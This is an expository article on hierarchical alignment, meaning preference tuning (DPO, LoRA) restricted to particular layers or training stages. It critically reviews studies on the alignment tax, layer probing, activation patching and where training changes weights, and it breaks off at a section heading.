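# Hierarchical alignment of language models: tuning preferences by layer or by stage

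## Preference tuning and its side effects

In hierarchical alignment, developers split a language model's preference tuning into parts and apply each to different layers of the model or at a different stage of training. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people, or a judging model, preferred. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a tone and declines dangerous requests. It usually updates the whole model at once, so improving one behaviour can weaken another. For example, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may solve fewer mathematics problems. Developers use hierarchical methods to try to limit this damage. The phrase "hierarchical alignment" also has a separate meaning, training a model to rank a developer's system instructions above a user's, as Shi, Wan and colleagues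 did in *Don't Forget the Enjoin* (2025).

### A stack of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the numbers, computes a correction and adds it to them. The result is a running representation that every layer takes over from the one below and amends for the one above. If hᵢ is the representation that enters layer i, and fᵢ is everything that layer computes, then the next layer receives

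hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + fᵢ(hᵢ)

Each layer works in two steps, using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Attention uses four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) to bring in information from other positions in the text. A feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the representation into a probability for every possible next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two smaller models common in research on tuning by layer, have 28 and 32.

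Each layer passes its representation to the next, so changing the weights of layer 10 changes the input to layer 11 and everything computed from there to the output, even if the weights above layer 10 stay the same. The layers below layer 10 compute the same results as before for the same text, though their input changes once the altered model generates a different word. Restricting an update to a few layers therefore limits which weights change, but the effects can still spread to other layers.

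### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l; the letters stand for "winner" and "loser". The older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model that predicts which response people would choose. An algorithm, usually one called PPO, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. A model trained on the score alone can drift into text that the reward model rates badly wrong, so the objective charges for drift:

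average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being tuned gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the tuned model, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

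Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: for a given reward r, the best model makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, and a loss remains that needs nothing except the two models' probabilities:

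loss = −log σ(m)

m = β · ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The logarithms are natural, m is the margin, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The loss has no KL term; according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model.

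Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and m = 0. Since σ(0) = ½, the loss is −ln ½ ≈ 0.693 for every pair. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 0.5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.5. The margin is then 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1, σ(0.1) is about 0.525, and the loss falls to 0.644. If both changes were reversed, the loss would rise to 0.744.

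Real movements can be even smaller. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025, rewritten in 2026), Chen, Dong and Zhang tuned one block of consecutive layers at a time. In the 2026 version, the best block reached an average loss of 0.675 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.656 on Llama-3.1-8B, on pairs outside the training set. If every pair had the same margin, those losses would correspond to margins of roughly 0.04 and 0.08. A difference in the third decimal place of such a loss is small, and the loss alone doesn't show how that difference affects the text a model writes.

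Two properties of the loss matter for side effects. First, it depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the preferred response can become less likely. If its log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 2, the loss is again 0.644. Second, the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. If the pairs are about polite answers, it has no term for translation or arithmetic, and the model can lose either ability while the loss falls.

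### LoRA, and why parameter counts matter

Whole-model tuning can adjust every weight, but for a large model that takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains small added matrices instead. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and the layer computes

W₀x + BAx

where x is now the input to the matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is their shared inner dimension, often 8 or 16. B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model is an exact copy of the original, and a DPO run with LoRA that uses this original as its reference starts at a loss of 0.693.

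A full matrix has inputs × outputs weights, while a LoRA pair of rank r has only r × (inputs + outputs), according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). In GPT-3, one attention matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights, and its LoRA pair at rank 8 has 196,608. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 96 layers takes 192 such pairs, or 37.7 million trainable parameters in a model of 175 billion. With this setup, Hu and colleagues got 73.8% on a task of turning questions into database queries, the same score they list for training every weight. Such scores measure how well the model learned the new task, but not what it forgot.

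LoRA is also useful for hierarchical alignment because a developer can add its matrices to some layers and leave the others unchanged. But the number of trainable parameters grows with both the rank and the number of adapted layers, so adapting a third of the layers trains about a third as many parameters as adapting all of them at the same rank. If the smaller update does less harm than whole-model tuning, either its location or its size could be the reason. To tell which, a researcher needs a capacity-matched control, a comparison model with the same number of trainable parameters spread over all layers at a lower rank.

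### Interference and the alignment tax

Interference occurs when a change made to improve one behaviour worsens another. The alignment tax is the loss of general ability, or of another wanted behaviour, that alignment training causes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it for safety and reasoning as the model's average reasoning score before safety training minus the score after it, with negative results counted as zero.

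*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the measurement that made the term familiar. The team trained GPT-3 on written demonstrations, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its outputs, and then ran PPO against that reward model. They called the result InstructGPT, and people chose its final 175-billion-parameter version over GPT-3 about 85% of the time. However, plain PPO lowered scores considerably on several standard tests. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

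| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first three tests, the model trained on demonstrations alone lost far less than the PPO model, which suggests that the preference stage caused most of the damage there. HellaSwag does not fit that pattern. Continuing to train on ordinary pretraining text during PPO (last column) recovered most of the loss, with exceptions. For example, on DROP with no worked examples in the prompt, the score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.23.

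Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL penalty to a hundred times its default on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Performance on SQuAD and DROP still fell, and the reward dropped considerably. The penalty probably failed to prevent the declines because it compares the tuned model with the original on responses to the training prompts, which may not test the affected abilities. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept all its abilities.

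Safety training has caused larger losses in accuracy in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, the model's mean accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science was 63.40%. Training on short, direct refusals reduced the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully from 60.4% to 0.8%, but also reduced mean accuracy to 32.49%. With refusals that included long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.31%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions harmfully. The model was trained to imitate written answers, without preference pairs, so DPO may not cause losses of the same size. Accuracy also fell in two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. In one of them, LIMO32B,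 training on the longer refusals lowered the score on a science test by about eight points and did not improve safety.

Other measurements of the tax are smaller. Sun and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 65.50 over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before safety training. After training with five existing methods, the average was between 59.95 and 63.49, and with their own method it was 64.82. At 1.5 billion parameters, their method and one of the five existing methods scored above the starting model, the latter by a tenth of a point. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" bring about, a stronger claim than these figures support. The averages are also noisy, because one of the five tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, and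 a single extra correct answer there raises the average by two thirds of a point.

### Where the conflict comes from

Sun and colleagues also derive where the tax arises in a single training step. The gradient of a loss gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. If the safety and reasoning gradients are multiplied weight by weight and the products add up to a negative number, the two objectives push the weights in opposing directions overall, and the safety step reduces reasoning ability roughly in proportion to its size. Their remedy is to remove the part of the safety gradient that points against the reasoning gradient. They describe this as "effectively eliminating" the tax, although their 7-billion-parameter model still finished 0.68 points below its starting average.

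The same sum gives the clearest reason to tune only part of a model. A frozen weight does not change, so its product drops out of the sum. If the products that make the sum negative are mostly in certain layers, and the model can learn the new behaviour without changing those layers, then freezing them should reduce the alignment tax with little loss of the new behaviour. Both conditions need to be tested experimentally. The two objectives may instead have agreed in the frozen layers, and the derivation holds only for small steps, whereas training takes many.

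Some of the conflict is in the data, and choosing which layers to tune can't remove it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common case, in which judges rate helpfulness and safety separately but the training method combines the ratings into one score. That score fixes how much of one is traded for the other, and improving one can degrade the other. The choice of preference pairs also matters. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), forgetting rose with a risk score computed for each pair and reached 3.48% in the riskiest of five groups.

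### Dividing the work by depth or by stage

Restricted tuning, the first way of dividing alignment, updates only chosen layers, attention heads or blocks. A block is a run of consecutive layers, such as the first, middle or last third of the stack. The method called hierarchical alignment, published by Chen and colleagues in October 2025, uses such blocks.

A small update to a few layers can still do a lot of harm. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA adapters in every fourth layer (eight of 32). The adapters amounted to 0.034% of the model's parameters. The objective was a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token and adds a term to keep the preferred response likely. In most of the 647 pairs, the preferred response was a long analytical answer about a company filing, and the rejected one was a shorter answer without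 its figures and dates. The rest paired a correct tool call with a wrong one. Over eight training runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting facts from filings, 3.52 points at writing tool calls, and about 30 points at sorting requests under five fixed labels.

The preference pairs included neither fact extraction nor sorting, so absence from the training data does not explain the gap. Yuan suggests that training on long answers does the most harm on tasks that require only a label, but notes that three tasks are too few to establish this. More than 96% of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely, which lowers the DPO loss just as making preferred ones more likely does. The study did not tune the whole model for comparison, so it cannot show whether tuning eight layers did less harm than tuning all 32 would have. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6%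 under exact-match scoring but 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer, so most of the apparent loss was a change in formatting.

Stage-wise alignment trains a model for different behaviours one after another instead of together. This doesn't by itself protect the earlier behaviours, since a later stage can change the same weights. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the original Qwen model scored 40.76% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions. Reasoning training raised the reasoning score to 63.40% and the rate of harmful answers to 60.4%. Safety training with direct refusals then reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but the reasoning score fell to 32.49%, below that of the original model.

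## Why different layers might carry different behaviours

Restricted tuning reduces interference only if training the frozen layers would have done more harm than good. The hope that such layers exist is based on a common picture of the transformer, in which early layers handle grammar, later layers handle meaning, and a behaviour such as refusing a request is handled at its own depth. If that picture is right, a developer could train one behaviour without changing the layers that produce another.

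### The arithmetic of freezing a layer

The sum that Sun and colleagues derived over individual weights splits into one term per layer. Call the behaviour in training A and the behaviour to preserve B, each with its own loss. Let aᵢ be the gradient of A's loss with respect to the weights of layer i, and bᵢ the gradient of B's loss with respect to the same weights. One step of gradient descent with step size η moves the weights of layer i by −η·aᵢ. For a small move, a loss changes by roughly its gradient times the move, added up over all the weights. This gives

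change in B's loss ≈ −η · Σᵢ (aᵢ · bᵢ)

change in A's loss ≈ −η · Σᵢ (aᵢ · aᵢ)

The dot product aᵢ · bᵢ is Sun and colleagues' weight-by-weight sum, taken over one layer. As a layer learns A, it helps B if its product is positive and harms B if it is negative. Freezing a layer removes its term from both sums.

Suppose a model has two layers of one weight each, and the loss gradients for two objectives, A and B, are (1, 2) and (1, −1). Multiplying the two gradients in each layer gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the first layer and 2 × (−1) = −2 for the second. If both layers take a gradient step on A's loss with a small step size η, A's loss falls by (1 + 4)η = 5η, but B's loss rises by η because the products add up to −1. Updating only the first layer lowers B's loss by η, but A's loss also falls by only η, one fifth of the gain from the full update at the same step size.

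| Update | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | −5η | +η |
| First layer only | −η | −η |
| Second layer only | −4η | +2η |
| Both layers, without the part of A's gradient that opposes B's | −4.5η | 0 |

The last row applies the remedy of Sun and colleagues, which here changes A's gradient from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5). This keeps nine tenths of A's gain and leaves B's loss unchanged, so freezing a whole layer gives up far more of A's gain than necessary. However, the remedy requires B's gradient, and therefore data for B, throughout training, whereas a developer who freezes a layer has to establish only once that the layer does harm.

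The developer could in principle recover A's gain by training the first layer with a step five times as large, but the formula is an approximation whose error grows roughly with the square of the step, so the error would be about 25 times as large. The gradients also change during training. Each layer's gradient depends on the weights of all the other layers, and a product that is positive at the first step may be negative a thousand steps later. Most training runs also use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and so changes how much each product counts.

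Restricted tuning has an advantage only if some layers do less harm than others for the same amount of learning. If helpful and harmful products occur in the same proportions at every depth, freezing two thirds of the layers removes about two thirds of both the interference and the learning, and a smaller step size for the whole model would do the same. None of the studies below measured the ratio of harm to learning in each layer, but they offer indirect evidence based on where a model holds information and where training changes it.

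### What probes can read at each depth

The idea of "syntax early, meaning late" comes largely from probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can use.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used eight labelling tasks to probe BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They kept its weights frozen and used two measures to find where the 24-layer version held the information for each task. First, they gave a probe a weighted mix of all the layers and checked which layers received the most weight. Then they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each extra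 layer raised the score. Both measures put the main tasks in the same order, from earlier to later layers: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

The model has no clean boundary between grammar layers and meaning layers. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but semantic information was spread across most of the network, and for two of the semantic tasks the mixing weights were close to uniform. For many tasks, the two measures also gave different depths, with the largest gains in score in layers 1 to 7 and the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The order from grammar to meaning also holds only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes limited to the lower layers labelled Toronto a place. With more layers,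 they identified it as the thing being beaten and then relabelled it an organisation.

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, probed BERT after further training as well. They trained it on three question-answering datasets and ran probes on every layer, and for comparison they did the same with pretrained BERT models that had not had this further training. They describe a sequence of phases, with general properties of language in the earlier layers and the solution of the task in the later ones. Yet the training barely changed the probes' accuracy on named entities, coreference and relations between entities, although the trained model could now answer reading questions with a score of 87.9 on the SQuAD test. For these three tasks, what a probe could read stayed almost the same while the model's behaviour changed a great deal.

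Neither study looked at refusal, honesty or tone, so applying their findings about grammar and meaning to alignment behaviours relies on analogy. BERT also differs from today's assistants in that it isn't built to continue text, though van Aken and colleagues report similar preliminary results for a small GPT-2, which is. The larger problem is that probing a layer may not predict the effects of training it. Tenney and colleagues point out that finding a pattern in a representation does not show how the model uses it. It is even weaker evidence of what training the weights at that depth would do. For example, a probe may read grammar from layer 5 even if training layer 5 on preference pairs would mainly alter the model's tone.

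### Swapping activations between two models

Changing a model's internal representations and watching the output gives stronger evidence than only reading them. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, October 2025) did this with activation patching, which copies internal representations from one model into another. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with 16 layers, and its instruct version, which was trained to follow instructions, and tested them on 80 preference pairs from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

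For each pair of responses, Chaudhury measured the base model's preference gap, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Chaudhury then replaced the base model's representation at one layer with the instruct model's representation of the same text, ran the remaining layers, and measured the gap again. The change in the gap is that layer's causal effect. The instruct model's activations widened the gap, mostly in the middle of the stack, near layer 8. Chaudhury concluded that alignment passes through a narrow bottleneck there.

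A second analysis, which Chaudhury presents as confirmation, is harder to interpret. It used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect of a swap from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. A larger distance at layer 8 therefore predicts a smaller gain, the reverse of what one would expect if that distance carried the alignment. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated, because each layer adds to the representation below it, so the zero coefficients don't show that the other fifteen layers are irrelevant.

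The figures on variance conflict as well. Chaudhury rebuilt the instruct model's activations from their four largest components, and these reproduced the whole effect at layer 9 (161.6, against 160.3 for the full activations). The text says the four components hold about 15% of the variance, but a table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. The result would be striking if 15% is right, because a small part of the activations would then produce nearly all of the effect. If the components hold 98.6% of the variance, the result is unsurprising, since they are almost the full activations.

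Chaudhury is also unclear about which kind of training the experiment examined. The paper says the instruct model was produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, but labels it DPO in a figure and calls it preference-aligned in the discussion. If the first description is correct, the swap did not compare a model before and after preference tuning. Chaudhury acknowledges that one model pair and a small sample limit the conclusions.

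Even a larger and cleaner version of the experiment would not show which layers to train. The representation at layer 8 contains everything the lower layers have added, so copying it into the base model brings in the combined effect of the instruct model's layers up to that depth. A large effect therefore does not show that layer 8's own weights are responsible. By the same reasoning, a complete swap at the final layer should make the base model's output nearly identical to the instruct model's. The small effects that Chaudhury reports for late layers are hard to reconcile with this, unless the swaps were partial or the two models barely differed on these pairs.

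### Preference signals under six algorithms

A June 2026 comparison gives reason to doubt that preferences are located at one fixed depth in a model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tuned three instruct models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using rank-16 LoRA in the attention matrices. They compared six preference algorithms: DPO, PPO, GRPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and SimPO works like DPO without the frozen reference model. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference penalty to ordinary imitation training.

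For each layer, they subtracted the rejected response's representation from the preferred response's and trained a probe to tell this difference from its negative. Chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives the layer where the probe was most accurate and its accuracy there.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11 (84.4%) | 24 (89.0%) | 19 (76.6%) |
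| DPO | 13 (80.3%) | 20 (84.7%) | 18 (76.7%) |
| PPO | 11 (84.7%) | 22 (89.0%) | 18 (76.6%) |
| SimPO | 11 (84.6%) | 24 (89.1%) | 18 (76.6%) |
| GRPO | 13 (94.6%) | 20 (94.8%) | 19 (81.8%) |
| KTO | 24 (95.8%) | 25 (97.0%) | 22 (92.2%) |
| ORPO | 25 (78.6%) | 22 (85.4%) | 18 (76.9%) |

In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, preference was easiest to read in the middle third of the layers before training and after DPO, but in the last third after KTO or ORPO. A developer who decided to train those layers would therefore choose a different block depending on the algorithm and on whether they measured before or after training. In SmolLM3-3B, the layer where preference was easiest to read hardly changed except under KTO.

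The jump in Llama may look larger than it is. Sinha and colleagues describe accuracy curves with two humps, one in the early-middle layers and one in the middle-late layers, so a modest change in the height of either hump can move the peak from one to the other. ORPO's peak in Llama also comes from a badly damaged model. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests answers to varied questions, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The probes for different algorithms used different versions of the preference dataset, so some of KTO's high accuracy may come from its data rather than the algorithm.

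Probe accuracy and behaviour diverged again after DPO, which lowered the best probe accuracy in Llama by about four percentage points while the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal, since they did not disable or replace any component to see whether the behaviour depended on it.

### Where training changes the weights

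Comparing a model's weights before and after whole-model tuning shows where the tuning acts more directly than studying representations, which combine the effects of many layers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, using public models trained with seven algorithms, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights changed by no more than 0.00001. The share was 81.4% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

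Changing a small part of each model was enough, but this supports restricted tuning less than it first appears to, because nearly every weight matrix at every depth had a similar share of the changed weights. Only the normalization layers, which rescale the representation, stayed almost fixed. The changes also differed from a LoRA update. A LoRA pair of rank 8 can produce a change of rank at most 8, whereas the changes after DPO in the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 99.8% of the highest possible rank.

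Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated DPO training from the start, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new model matched the first to within 0.0001 on every weight, and its average score on five reasoning and knowledge tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for full training. They had to complete the full run first to identify which weights to update. Some of that selection might be reusable across runs, because two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

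These results fit poorly with the idea that each behaviour has its own block, but they don't refute it. Layers with an equal share of changed weights need not affect behaviour equally, and many small changes at all depths could add up to a difference that shows most clearly in the middle, as in Chaudhury's swaps. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that all the layers must be updated to recover the fully tuned model's behaviour, but their experiments show only that ordinary training does update them all. A model with two thirds of its layers frozen might reach similar behaviour through different weights, but they did not test this.

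The sparsity also depends on the training text being close to what the model would already write. In Zephyr-7B, which developers trained with DPO without first training it on similar text, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. These models store weights in bfloat16, in which values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Smaller changes can disappear in rounding, so some of the weights that count as unchanged may have moved slightly during training.

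The even spread suggests that a block may be too large a unit for limiting interference. If the weights that harm B are scattered through every layer, freezing a block also freezes many harmless and useful ones, so the developer would do better to choose individual weights.

### Locating a behaviour and changing it

The main objection to choosing layers by inspection comes from research on editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps a researcher decide where to edit it. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

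They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They took a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and added random noise to the representation of "Paris", which made the correct answer much less likely. They then restored the clean representation in a window of five layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They used ROME to change a fact. This editing method makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tried each edit at nine layers, one at a time.

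Edits did not work best where tracing had found the fact, so the fact's location was not a guide to where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The correlation between tracing and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model.

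ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so failures there probably account for most of the variance. Almost any layer would work for this kind of edit, so the 94.7% does not prove that finding the right layer is crucial.

The result held in harder tests. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and other variants, and they added ordinary gradient training confined to one layer or five, which is close to restricted tuning on a very small scale. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. Location also did not predict interference, which they measured by whether an edit left related facts unchanged, such as the model's answer about Marseille after an edit about Paris.

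Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some do. Since each layer adds to a shared representation, an edit at one depth can override what layers at another depth contribute. The same may be true of preference tuning. Even if a better version of Chaudhury's experiment proved that refusal depends on layer 8, training layer 8 might not teach refusal any better than training layer 3 or 12, or do any less harm to other behaviours.

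A defender of restricted tuning could argue that single facts are a poor guide to behaviours. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they caution that other kinds of knowledge and larger models may differ. A refusal has to work across thousands of different requests, and perhaps fewer layers can produce it, but nobody has shown this with the methods described here.

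A better reply is that a developer can restrict tuning without knowing where a behaviour resides, by training different layers, measuring both behaviours, and choosing layers in which the products aᵢ · bᵢ are favourable. Learned layer rankings and tests that remove a trained adapter from one block to see what the model loses both follow this approach. The objection from fact editing does not apply to such measurements, because it concerns predictions made from location alone. But a developer who relies on them gives up the general argument about grammar, meaning and depth. The choice of best block is then specific to one model, one dataset and one algorithm, and the shifting peaks in the 2026 comparison suggest repeating the search whenever one of these changes.

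## The block-by-block method of 2025

The method called "hierarchical alignment" relies on the general argument about grammar, meaning and depth. Yukun Zhang and Qi Dong published the first version in October 2025. They divided a model's layers into three blocks, assigned each block a function, and tuned one block at a time. They reported that this improved fluency and logic more than whole-model DPO did, and that it avoided the alignment tax. The 2026 revision, by Chen, Dong and Zhang, added stricter controls and made much weaker claims.

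### Two hypotheses about depth

Zhang and Dong's first hypothesis is that a well-trained language model processes text in functional blocks, from syntax in the first layers to facts and intent in the last. They base it on earlier interpretability research, mainly van Aken and colleagues' probes of BERT.

The second hypothesis connects the blocks to training. Each objective, such as better factuality, has its own loss ℓ, and the gradient of that loss should be much larger in the matching block k than in any other block j:

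average ‖∂ℓ/∂Θₖ‖ ≫ average ‖∂ℓ/∂Θⱼ‖

Θₖ is the set of weights in block k, the bars denote the length of the gradient, and the average is over training examples. If the hypothesis is true, tuning only the matching block should achieve most of what tuning the whole model would.

The length of an objective's gradient in a block measures how sensitive the objective is to that block's weights, but not whether updating them harms another behaviour. Suppose a model has two blocks of one weight each. The gradient of objective A is (1, 0.1), mostly in the first block, and that of objective B is (−0.1, −1), mostly in the second. Updating both blocks with a gradient step of size η on A's loss lowers A's loss by 1.01η and raises B's by 0.2η. With the second block frozen, A's loss falls by η and B's rises by 0.1η. Freezing halves the harm to B and gives up only about 1% of A's improvement, but the harm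 was already small. If the gradients were (1, 1) and (−1, −1) instead, B's loss would rise by as much as A's fell.

So the better the second hypothesis holds, the less interference whole-model tuning should cause under plain gradient descent. A large alignment tax would be evidence against the hypothesis, although Zhang and Dong cite the tax as a reason for their method. This objection is weaker for an optimizer such as Adam, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, so freezing those weights could prevent more harm. Zhang and Dong report no gradient measurements, so the second hypothesis remains an assumption.

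### From objective to block

Zhang and Dong split the stack into thirds, as evenly as the number of layers allows. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each of its blocks has 10 or 11. They assign functions as follows:

| Block | Layers | Assigned function |
|---|---|---|
| Local | First third | Syntax, grammar, fluency |
| Intermediate | Middle third | Coherence between sentences, logic |
| Global | Last third | Factuality, relevance, following instructions, reasoning |

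To apply the method, a developer picks an objective and looks up its block. The developer then freezes the model and adds LoRA matrices to the self-attention modules in that block. The developer trains these matrices with DPO and merges them into the original weights, so the finished model has the same structure as before.

Zhang and Dong adapt only attention because it combines information from different parts of the text. They leave the feed-forward networks unchanged because these typically store much of a model's knowledge. This protects existing knowledge, but it also means that tuning for factuality doesn't change the weights where, by their account, most facts are stored. The tuned model might still use its knowledge better.

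The objective affects only which block is tuned, since the loss and the data are the same for every objective. A developer who wants better factuality and one who wants better instruction following would both tune the global block on the same pairs and get the same model, apart from random variation.

The experiment used the same dataset for every block, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. No block received pairs chosen for grammar, coherence or factuality. The experiment therefore compares three places to train one general objective, but doesn't test whether teaching different objectives in different blocks reduces interference between those objectives.

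A direct test would need a separate set of preference pairs for each objective. A researcher would tune each block on each set and check whether every objective did best in its assigned block. Zhang and Dong also tuned each block in a separate copy of the model, so no model learned different behaviours in different blocks. They left combinations, such as local plus global, to future work.

Their predictions about coherence are also partly inconsistent. They assign coherence to the intermediate block but predict that tuning the global block will improve it most. They describe the intermediate block's poor result on coherence as contrary to their initial hypothesis, and count the global block's good result as support. A good result for either block would have agreed with one of the two statements.

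### The experiment and the net win rate

Zhang and Dong used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, both already trained as assistants. For each, they compared the starting model (which they call the base model), a version with LoRA in all layers (their whole-model DPO), and three versions with LoRA in one block each. At the same rank, the all-layer version has about three times as many trainable parameters as a single-block version, and they included no capacity-matched control. In the experimental section, they do not report the LoRA rank, learning rate, number of training pairs or any repeated training runs.

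DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judged pairs of responses on grammar and fluency, coherence and logic, factuality, and relevance and instruction following. Each comparison covered about 500 pairs of responses per starting model, for a total of 996 to 998 across the two models.

The main measure is the net win rate, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties. It runs from −1, if the first model loses every time, to +1, if it always wins. On grammar, the global block had 728 wins, 104 losses and 166 ties against whole-model DPO:

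(728 − 104) / 998 = 0.625

The block won 73% of all comparisons, and 87.5% of those without a tie. Ties bring the net win rate closer to zero. On factuality, for example, the same block had 187 wins, 121 losses and 690 ties. It won 61% of the comparisons without a tie, but its net win rate was only 0.066. These are the pooled results for both models:

| Comparison | Grammar | Coherence | Factuality | Relevance |
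|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local block against whole-model DPO | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Intermediate block against whole-model DPO | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Global block against whole-model DPO | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Whole-model DPO against base model | +0.62 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

The last row uses a different opponent, so its figures are not on the same scale as the others. The introduction to the October 2025 version still compares the global block's scores (+0.63 on grammar and +0.10 on coherence) with those of whole-model DPO (+0.62 and −0.12), without naming either opponent. A reader could easily conclude that the global block improved the base model's coherence, but Zhang and Dong did not measure that.

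### Did the blocks avoid the alignment tax?

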